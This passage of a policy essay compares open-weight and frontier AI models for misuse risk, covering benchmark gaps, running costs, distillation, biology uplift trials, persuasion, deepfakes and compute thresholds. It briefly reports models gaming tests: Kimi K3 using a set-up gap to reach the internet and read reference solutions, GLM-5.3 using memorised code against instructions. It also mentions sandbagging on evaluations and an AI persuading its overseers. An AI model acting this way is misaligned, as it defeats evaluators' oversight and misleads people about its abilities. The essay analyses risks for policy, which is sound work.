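Two models with the same score on a test may not be equally useful outside it. For example, in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, the model scored 75% on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. GLM-5.2 also did significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on a private test, although Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

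One explanation is that GLM-5.2 had seen the public problems, or very similar ones, in training. Another is that the tests require different work. SWE-bench Verified consists of fixing reported faults, while PortBench involves rewriting whole programs in another programming language. In either case, the public test would underestimate the lag for someone who needs the model to do the harder work.

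Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised a similar doubt about Kimi K3 in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), writing that it typically matched or trailed the leading closed models on the usual tests but showed some brittleness. Models can also get test answers without working them out. Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* describes a test by the research firm Frontier Security in which a gap in the set-up let Kimi K3 reach the internet and look up the reference solutions. Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code it remembered from training, but the model repeatedly did and used that code to reach correct answers.

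Closed models have also been caught cheating in both ways, so cheating makes the measured lag too short only if it raises open-weight models' scores more than closed models' scores. Tests on new, private material protect best against cheating, and GLM-5.2 did worst on those tests.

For a particular harm, the useful date is when an open-weight model becomes good enough for the step that was holding attackers back. A general index may not visibly change at that point, and even an accurate measure of the lag doesn't show whether the ability matters for that harm. The months between GLM-5.3 and the frontier are irrelevant to the romance scammer, and the lag can't be measured for an attack that no model can yet carry out.

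### The cost of running an open-weight model

Running a large open-weight model takes expensive chips. In April, Lambert guessed that a model the size of Mythos might have 8 trillion parameters and need about 100 high-end chips, costing roughly $10,000 a day. He concluded that far fewer people could use such a model than could download it. He offered these figures only as a rough illustration, since Anthropic had not published the model's size.

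GLM-5.3 turned out to need much less hardware. Z.ai said that the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from later training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). GLM-5.2 can run on the eight chips that Saxe described. At Lambert's implied price of $100 per chip per day, those would cost about $800 a day, roughly in line with the $1,000 or so that Ament and colleagues spent on computing for each Firefox attack. An open-weight model can evidently match a much more expensive closed model on an important task while being smaller than people assume the closed model is.

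Paying a hosting company by the token is cheaper still for occasional use. AISI calculated the cost of a 100-million-token run on its simulated networks from the developers' advertised prices:

| Model | Cost of one run |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | About $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | About $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 |

Most of those tokens must be text the model has already processed, because an agent rereads its earlier work at every step. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists GLM-5.2 at $1.40 per million tokens of new input and $0.26 per million tokens of repeated input. On narrow tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The difference was much larger between Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $0.28.

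An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but the repeated attempts would help only with steps the model sometimes gets right. A hosting company may keep logs, so an attacker who wants no records at all has to obtain the eight chips needed to run the model themselves.

These costs might stop a teenager but would not stop an organised criminal group. The obstacle also tends to shrink over time. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best frontier models from a year earlier or less. That finding covers general performance, and the lag could well be longer for hacking with models run on home computers.

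### Do open-weight models depend on frontier models?

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer can send a strong closed model many thousands of questions and train its own model to imitate the answers, which may be much cheaper than working out how to produce them independently. If open-weight developers could keep up only by distillation, access to frontier models would be the bottleneck for the spread of capabilities, and closed developers could lengthen the lag by detecting and blocking the copying.

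US officials and companies have repeatedly accused Chinese developers of distilling US models. In July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation of US models. Moonshot has not responded, according to Business Standard. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen team of large-scale campaigns to distill Claude, and complained to the US Senate Banking Committee in a letter of 10 June. Axios reported that researchers at the security company Graphistry had suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, did not reply to a request for comment.

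Distillation may well have taken place, but that would not show how much it contributed. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote that he did not think distillation could explain away Kimi K3's performance. His doubt deserves some weight because OpenAI has reportedly asked the government to consider restricting open releases tied to unauthorised distillation. Uren reports that Lambert also thinks people overstate the effect of distillation, and that it matters less as training methods change. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Lambert says the simplest explanation is that Z.ai is very good at what it does, and points out that the company has been developing this line of models since 2021.

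Z.ai's account of GLM-5.3 is consistent with both explanations. According to Axios, the company trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. A model can learn this way without another model's answers, because a program can check whether each attempt worked. But the practice took place in post-training, the stage after the base model is built, and developers can also train on another model's answers in that stage. Attributing every gain to post-training therefore doesn't rule out distillation.

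The speed at which open-weight models acquire abilities that closed developers withhold is better evidence of whether they depend on copying closed models. If copying were essential, these abilities should spread unusually slowly, because the copier cannot collect the answers. Kimi K3 fits that prediction. It has respectable general scores but produced no complete exploits, and The Decoder's headline suggests distillation as a possible reason. GLM-5.3 does not fit, because Z.ai probably had few answers from the restricted Mythos Preview to copy. However, Z.ai could still have learned a lot from closed models on general sale, and learning ordinary programming from them would also make a model better at building exploits.

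Training the same base model twice, with and without a frontier model's outputs, would directly measure how much distillation contributes. Until someone does that, it seems most likely that distillation shortens the lag, but that the strongest open-weight developers could make much of the progress without it.

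## Biology: trials of what model access adds for people

Open-weight models already outscore human experts on written tests about laboratory work with viruses. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied the company's first open-weight model, compared 13 such models on text questions from the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio, a non-profit, developed the test to measure how well people and models solve problems that come up in experiments. Human experts scored 21.1% on these questions, Beam scored 52%, and GLM-5.2, the best of the 13, scored 56.4%. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the latest models scored 55% to 61% on a different selection of the test's questions.

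Judging by these scores, an attacker would lose little by using an open-weight model. But a biological attack also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, none of which a written test measures. The questions are also easier for the model because experts wrote them in precise technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, or may fail to notice a wrong answer. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) also suggests that existing tests, which use charts and images selected for scientific papers, may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work.

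### What a randomised trial compares

An uplift trial measures how much AI models help people accomplish a task. Researchers usually assign people at random to two groups, one with AI models and the internet, the other with only the internet, and compare how many succeed. Without the internet-only group, they couldn't tell whether the successful participants needed the models or would have managed with videos and textbooks. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill and motivation, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the models.

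If a trial's comparison group can use only the internet, the trial measures what AI in general adds. Whether frontier access is the bottleneck depends on how much a frontier model adds for someone who could otherwise download GLM-5.2, which this comparison can't measure.

### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Between June and August 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence.

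The team randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked. Everyone received safety training but no technical instruction, worked alone, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model. The team had registered its main measure in advance, so it could not pick a more flattering one afterwards.

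That measure was completion of all three core tasks. Four people with models completed them (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference in success rates on this task was significant (79.7% against 62.5%). The team also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

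Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they had not planned before the trial.

| Measure | Success with models, relative to internet only | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three core tasks, observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Three core tasks, statistical model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task of this kind, statistical model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

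The last row gives the often-quoted estimate that models made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed. If the statistical model's assumptions hold, the true ratio for a typical task has a 95% chance of lying between 0.74 and 2.62. (Two of the intervals end at 2.62 by coincidence.) So the models of mid-2025 very probably did not triple a novice's chance of success, but they may have more than doubled it, left it unchanged, or lowered it by a quarter. The observed result for the core tasks is even less precise. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, the data are consistent with a success rate with AI anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%.

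The trial was less sensitive than its designers intended. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore poor evidence that models made no difference. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* claims only "some confidence there was not a large effect", which seems about right.

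The trial also provided a fully equipped laboratory. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a workspace or combine the separate tasks into one project. An attacker would have to do all three, and the trial did not test whether models help with them.

### Wrong advice or unpractised hands

One explanation for the small effect is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing or watching. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

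Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Researchers from SecureBio and the think-tank RAND tried to measure how much this mattered by reviewing the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models (Christopher Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). They focused on a choice of materials and method that participants could make entirely at a computer.

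According to the notebooks, only 29 people in the group with models used the right materials with the right method. Twelve people in the group completed the task, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%. The original analysis implied a rate of 21%, which suggested clumsy laboratory work, because it counted all 56 people who had requested the right materials. Many of them had also ordered the wrong materials and then used those instead.

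Sixty people in the group got as far as requesting materials. If a better model had led all 60 to the right choice, and 41% had then succeeded, roughly 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, since people who chose badly may also have been worse in the laboratory. Even by this estimate, about 35 of the 60 would have failed with perfect advice on this choice. Both explanations seem partly correct.

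The reanalysis matters most for how long the trial's result stays valid. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. A better model can remove the part of the failure that came from wrong advice, though it can't give anyone hands-on skill.

### Novices at a computer

Trials done entirely on a computer have found much larger effects. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four sets for which expert results were available. Most participants (89.6%) reported little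 difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting everything the models could offer. This suggests that a novice's skill at using a model may limit the result before the model's quality does.

The lower end of this interval, 2.63, is just above the upper end of the interval from the laboratory study. This doesn't show that most of the benefit disappears in laboratory work, because one study counts correct answers and the other counts completed tasks, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing uplift estimates from such different kinds of study. However, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes a similar pattern, with large gains in information, substantial gains in design, and low, uncertain gains over the whole process.

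Both of these trials used models from 2025. The earlier laboratory trials were very small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which reviews human trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists one with eight participants that found no evidence of uplift and one with ten whose results tended to favour the group with AI. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models, though Reflection AI says it has begun one.

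Before releasing Beam, Reflection AI ran a small trial, which it has since published. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using only the model assigned to them. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. An expert graded the written plans, but nobody tested them in a laboratory. Nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero. The average was 0.4 points for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but one participant's score of 56 made up about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's total.

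Kimi K3 scored 50.5% on the virology questions, more than twice the experts' score, but most novices using it failed to earn a single point in five hours. This is a clear case of a test score overstating how much a model helps its users.

Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't establish that, because it had no internet-only group and ten people per model are too few to measure rare successes. The median is also the wrong figure for judging the risk, because if one novice in ten can get much further than the rest, an attacker is more likely to come from that tenth. Even 56 points, however, do not mean that the plan would work. If participants used Beam with its trained refusals in place, those refusals may account for part of its lower score, and anyone who downloads the model can train them away.

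### The trial nobody has run

To find out whether frontier access is the bottleneck for a biological harm, researchers would need three groups doing the same work:

- people with only the internet;
- people with the internet and the best open-weight model, its refusals trained away;
- people with the internet and a frontier model without safeguards.

The difference between the first two groups is the uplift that no developer can now withdraw, and the difference between the last two is the most uplift that restricting the frontier model could prevent.

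Hong and colleagues had the first group and something close to the third, but their participants could switch freely between companies' models. Reflection AI compared two open-weight models with each other. A controlled trial listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* came closer. It reported uplift of 2.53 times with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times with the less capable Sonnet 4. The difference hints that model quality matters, but both models are closed.

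Cost is one likely reason why the full design doesn't exist. Suppose that 10% of novices would succeed with the open-weight model and 15% with the frontier model. A trial would need nearly 700 people in each group, about nine times as many as Hong and colleagues had, for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Counting intermediate steps as well as final success would reduce the number. Choosing tasks that more people can complete would also reduce it, but the trial would then provide less information about the hardest tasks.

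### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers can compare the models directly at much lower cost, without human participants. OpenAI did so before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) investigated how dangerous a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars could make the model. They removed its refusals and trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking. They compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and, to estimate marginal risk, with three open-weight models that anyone could already download.

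The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On another set of tests, which SecureBio ran, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On most of the tests, some existing open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released. The team concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was freely available.

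OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability in biology is meaningful help that lets novices create known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group decided that even the modified model did not reach this threshold, which contributed to the decision to release the gpt-oss models.

This is the kind of worst-case test that Tse and colleagues recommend, but Wallace and colleagues gave only their own model the extra training. The other open-weight models might have improved too, so the test probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. The comparison with o3 is also limited because o3 was not the most dangerous closed model of the day. OpenAI was already treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. And since these were question-and-answer tests, they share the limits of the virology test.

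Wallace and colleagues also found little sign that reducing biology training data had worked as a safeguard. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology material in gpt-oss's training data, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that reduction.

### Novices and experts

In February 2026, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" with weapons of mass destruction, according to Zhang's study of attacker profiles. In June, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

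This doesn't contradict the result of Hong and colleagues, who tested novices with models a year older. A group that already has a laboratory, materials and trained staff has overcome the obstacles that stopped most of those novices. It may still lack specialised knowledge or good judgement about a difficult problem, and a model can supply some of that. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that lone attackers gain mostly information and remain limited by expertise and physical work, while organised groups can turn the same information into operational capacity.

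States may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, but a modest gain can matter more in absolute terms. In an invented example, a novice's chance of success rises from 0.1% to 0.4%, which is a fourfold uplift but a gain of only 0.3 percentage points. A state laboratory's chance rises from 50% to 60%, which is an uplift of only 1.2 times but a gain of 10 percentage points. A trial that reported only ratios would make the novice look like the greater worry.

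Experts may also get more out of the same model. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what experiment to run next. The best two agents met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. An experienced scientist could provide such hints, which a novice generally could not. This is a small test from a company seeking partners for such work, but it fits the finding that models lose some of their value when novices use them.

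Physical work slows experts down as well. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

Frontier access is more likely to be the bottleneck for well-resourced experts than for novices, because experts have fewer other obstacles and can make better use of a stronger model. Anthropic's statement doesn't show that it is, because the company says that Mythos 5 would help such experts but not how much less GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 would help them. Many of the written tests can no longer separate the best models, so similar scores could hide a real difference on harder problems. A three-group trial with experienced scientists would be more informative than another one with beginners, and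 it would need fewer people if more of them finished.

### What forecasters expect

No trial can measure how often somebody will cause an epidemic, so researchers have asked people to estimate it. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how AI models' abilities and measures to reduce the risk would change that chance. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

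The two medians imply a limit on what model safeguards could achieve. If models account for the whole increase, keeping them from every attacker would remove 1.2 percentage points and leave the original 0.3%. Safeguards on closed models can't remove even the 1.2 points once open-weight models have the same abilities. Open-weight models may already match closed ones on the virologists' test. Hindustan Times describes scores of 55% to 61% as comparable to those of top teams, and GLM-5.2 scored 56.4% on the test's text questions.

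Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, whichever model the customer used, if any, so screening could also reduce the original 0.3%. However, models may help customers get around screening. In Reflection AI's simulated test of this ability, in which nobody ordered any DNA, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3, averaged 46.2%.

The Institute later surveyed 77 people about the laboratory trial before its results were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* that the median respondent expected 12% of novices to complete the core tasks without models and 27% with them. The virologists' forecasts, 30% and 40%, were the least accurate. People with a record of accurate forecasting came closest, but they too expected models to double the success rate.

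After learning the results, the respondents lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without. Their risk estimate would therefore rise by a smaller factor than laboratory success, presumably because they think other obstacles would remain. They did not expect such a gain soon, and their median forecast for a repeat with 2026 models was a success rate of 7%, rising to 11% by 2030. They made these forecasts before the SecureBio and RAND reanalysis, which gives some reason to think that 7% is too low.

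## Harms for which small or specialised models are enough

Like romance scams, some other harms don't require a model near the frontier. The tools that make fake nude images or redesign proteins, for example, are often specialised models. Experiments can show whether a stronger general model would make such harms worse. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly for political persuasion.

### What makes a model persuasive

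Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults discuss politics by text with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after. On average, a model shifted opinion by 9.4 points, measured as the difference in average opinion afterwards between the people it talked to and a control group that had no such conversation.

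The team varied the size of the models, their later training and their instructions, so it could compare what each contributed.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in training, all models | 1.59 |
| A later version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.50 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply, open-weight models | 2.32 |
| Training on 9,000 persuasive conversations, open-weight models | 0.26 (could be chance) |
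| A prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Information about the participant | 0.43 |

OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o's post-training made more difference than a tenfold increase in computation would. On the fitted trend, a hundredfold increase beyond the largest models of the time would add only 3.19 points.

The second model in the third row was trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, labelled with how far each person's opinion had moved. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and the second model picked the one it predicted would work best. With this help, Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, shifted opinions by about 9 points, up from about 6. That was at least as much as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which took roughly 50 times as much computation to train. The same procedure added only 0.63 points on average to the developers'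 own finished models. It therefore narrowed the gap between small and large models, whereas splitting up the work widened it in Nohl's test of flaw-finding.

The small model still scored slightly below a frontier model, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which reached 11.8 points in another of the experiments. The model that chose Llama's replies was also a version of GPT-4o, which the team had trained through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI could refuse that service to a propagandist. Current open-weight models are much stronger than GPT-4o was and could probably choose the replies instead, but the experiments didn't test this.

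### AI against expert persuaders

Later experiments might seem to suggest that persuasion requires frontier models after all. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six closed models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000, but the models still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The models also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In a separate test, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity raised it by 7 pence.

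No open-weight or small model took part, so the experiments can't show that one would have done worse. The team's explanation for the result suggests that one might have done nearly as well. The models wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the team held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models' lead over debaters who had since received coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero, and their checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

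Small models also write quickly, and their tendency to get facts wrong doesn't seem to hinder them much here. The retrained Llama model's 9 points are slightly above the debaters' 8.3, though the two studies used different issues and control groups.

Other evidence suggests that the choice of model does matter somewhat. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven closed models on 19,145 people. On a question about immigration, Claude Sonnet 4 raised support by 22.4 percentage points, Grok 4 by 18.8 and a campaign video by 13.5. An older Claude model had done no better than such videos, and Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to gains in general ability. But general ability can't be the whole explanation, because Grok 4 was the least persuasive model overall, even though its developer reported that it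 had doubled a leading OpenAI model's score on a hard general test. The prompt to use facts also made GPT-4.1 less persuasive, so it does not help with every model. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between model families, but with only three to five results for each family it could easily have missed one.

A modest advantage could still matter in a contest such as a close election. The gap between the retrained Llama model and the better GPT-4o was about 2.8 points right after a conversation. In the first study, around 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the second, 14% of the models' effect remained when the team contacted people again, mostly ten months later. If the gap shrinks at these rates, it would be about 1.1 points after a month and 0.4 after ten.

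Those figures apply only to people who talk with the chatbot. The typical conversation in the second study lasted 14 minutes, and the participants were paid volunteers. Someone who wants to sway an electorate has to find millions of people willing to argue with a chatbot, and a better model does little to help with that. Reaching people and holding their attention is probably the main bottleneck for mass persuasion. Data on what changes people's minds may be another. The second team withheld most of its transcripts, partly because people could use them, together with the measured changes in opinion, to train persuasive models.

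### Sexual deepfakes

A sexual deepfake is a fake sexual image or video of a real person, usually made without consent. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes of particular people, with just under 15 million downloads since November 2022. Of more than 2,000 that the researchers examined closely, 96% targeted women. Targets ranged from celebrities to Instagram users with few followers. The models' makers had adapted open-weight image generators, which takes little effort. Downloads are an imperfect measure of abuse, since someone can make any number of images from one download and many people share models privately.

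*The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) describes the rest of the supply, which consists of independently developed face-swapping models, software that makes them easy to use, and services that produce images to order. The largest website for such material received over a billion views between 2016 and 2023, and most of that period came before chatbots became popular.

Access to a frontier language model is not the bottleneck here. The technical work is done, and an offender needs only a convenient tool and somewhere to find it. A closed product can therefore make matters worse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, in a report cited in *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), accuses Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, of flooding the site with sexualised images of women and children. A developer can block such requests, which should reduce the number of casual offenders,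 but determined ones would still have the downloadable models.

### Fraud and disinformation

Much less is known about which models fraudsters use. Puri (2026), a researcher at RAND, points out in *Small models, big threats* that reports seldom name them. Puri cites an FBI figure of $2.9 billion lost in 2023 to business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as a colleague or supplier. But that total covers these scams whether or not the criminals used AI, and it is not broken down by tool.

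Puri therefore estimated how much computing a campaign would take. He chose past cases of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice cloning and deepfakes, broke each into the text, images and audio it required, and measured the computing needed to generate them with models of under 30 billion parameters. One older datacentre chip or a high-end Apple computer could handle most of the range he considered. Ten of the older chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for even his highest estimates.

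The disinformation case matched the scale of an automated campaign around the Brexit referendum, which produced about 50,000 to 100,000 posts. At 50 tokens each, 100,000 posts would take five million tokens and cost about 55 cents at the price Fort quoted for GPT-OSS-20b, or perhaps a few dollars if the provider charges more for output.

This shows that small models are affordable, but Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved they are good enough. His evidence is indirect. In two experiments, people correctly identified fake faces and voices made by small models only about 60% of the time. In a third, Claude 3.5 wrote phishing emails as persuasive as those of human experts. Open-weight models of under 32 billion parameters have since overtaken Claude 3.5 in a public ranking of chatbots, so they can probably write such emails too.

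The most direct test would be to run the same scam with a small model and a frontier model and compare how much money victims hand over, but no ethics board would allow it. The charity experiment is probably the closest permissible equivalent, and repeating it with a small open-weight model would cost little. Until someone does, the bottleneck for scammers seems most likely to be finding victims and collecting the money without being caught. A frontier model might raise the share of victims who pay, especially in long conversations.

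### Redesigned proteins and toxic molecules

Biology also has specialised models, including software that designs proteins. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether openly available design software could defeat the screening of DNA orders. They designed more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins entirely on computers, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. The screening programs could not reliably detect them.

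The researchers then worked with the makers of the screening programs on an update, which greatly improved detection but still missed a small fraction of the variants. According to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, they spent ten months on this and distributed the update to DNA companies worldwide. Two of the researchers, including the project's leader, work at Microsoft.

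Nobody made the redesigned proteins, so it is unknown whether they would have worked. Later laboratory tests with harmless proteins suggested that the design software may not be able to change a protein enough to evade updated screening while keeping the protein functional. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) gave four updated screening programs a harder test. Two performed well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two did better than the old ones. Because this screening looks for resemblance to known dangerous sequences, the researchers still expect it to become less effective as design software improves.

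In 2022 Urbina and colleagues changed a drug-design model to favour toxic molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* recounts that the model generated tens of thousands of molecules in under six hours, including known chemical weapons. The researchers synthesised none of them, and the toxicity of the new ones is only predicted.

In both cases, the design step needed a specialised model and people who knew how to use it. Wittmann and colleagues call DNA synthesis the "choke point", since a design is harmless until someone makes it. A frontier language model could still help an untrained person by operating the design software, but neither demonstration tested that.

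### Are these harms too small to matter?

Someone who holds the concentrated view could accept all of this but reply that it is irrelevant, because restrictions on frontier models exist to prevent catastrophes, and fake nudes and stolen savings, however cruel, are not catastrophes.

The reply is correct for deepfakes and ordinary fraud, for which small models are enough. These harms can add up to a great deal because so many people commit them. But the adequacy of small models for these harms is no evidence that someone could cause a pandemic with one.

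Persuasion is harder to classify. An election swung by AI could have very large consequences, though this is less likely than laboratory results suggest because the effects fade and people are hard to reach. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also mention the possibility that an AI system with goals of its own might win over the people who are supposed to check it. That system could well be a frontier model inside its developer's offices, and the existence of equally persuasive small models would not make it less dangerous.

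Protein design is the hardest case for the reply, because it belongs to the field in which Hendrycks and colleagues fear a catastrophe. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* predicts that screening may keep credible pandemic agents out of wide reach for many years, but that better protein design will gradually undermine it. If so, specialised software could weaken an important defence against pandemics whether or not access to frontier chatbots is restricted. Evading screening would still be only one step of an attack. A redesigned toxin does not spread from person to person, and the laboratory obstacles described earlier remain.

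The reply fails as a general rule because how much computing a model needs is a poor guide to how much damage it can help to do.

### Rules triggered by training compute

Several AI rules depend on exactly that guide. The European Union's AI Act, for example, treats a general model as a possible systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate for language models is

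training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens took about 7.5 × 10²³ operations, a thirteenth of the threshold. The model still became as persuasive as GPT-4o. A model at Puri's limit of 30 billion parameters would need about 56 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, more than three times as many as Llama-3.1-8B had.

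The model size required is also falling. Puri analysed results for over 5,000 open models and found that the number of parameters needed for a given score on a set of standard tests had dropped about tenfold in a year. He acknowledges that developers may have tuned some models to those tests, so the real improvement could be smaller.

Lowering the threshold to include Llama-3.1-8B would also bring in many harmless models. It would still miss what made that model persuasive, which was extra computation, used after the original training, to choose better replies. It would likewise miss the later work that produced the 35,000 deepfake models, whose makers started with someone else's finished image generator.

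Limits on access to chips have a similar weakness. Puri compared his simulated campaigns with five ordinary uses of AI, including spam detection, transcribing customer calls and predicting the structure of proteins. All five took more computing than any of the campaigns. One biomedical experiment used enough computing to generate hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content. A limit strict enough to stop the campaigns would therefore also stop these ordinary uses.

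A compute threshold is still useful for picking out the models most likely to have new and unexpected abilities, such as Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits. Puri grants that limits on computing can also restrain harms that grow with scale, such as mass surveillance. For harms that small models can cause, regulators could test what a model can do instead of counting operations. Puri warns that such tests go out of date quickly and that a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on them. The tests would also be hard to apply to tens of thousands of variants that anonymous users have uploaded.

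## What attackers have been seen using

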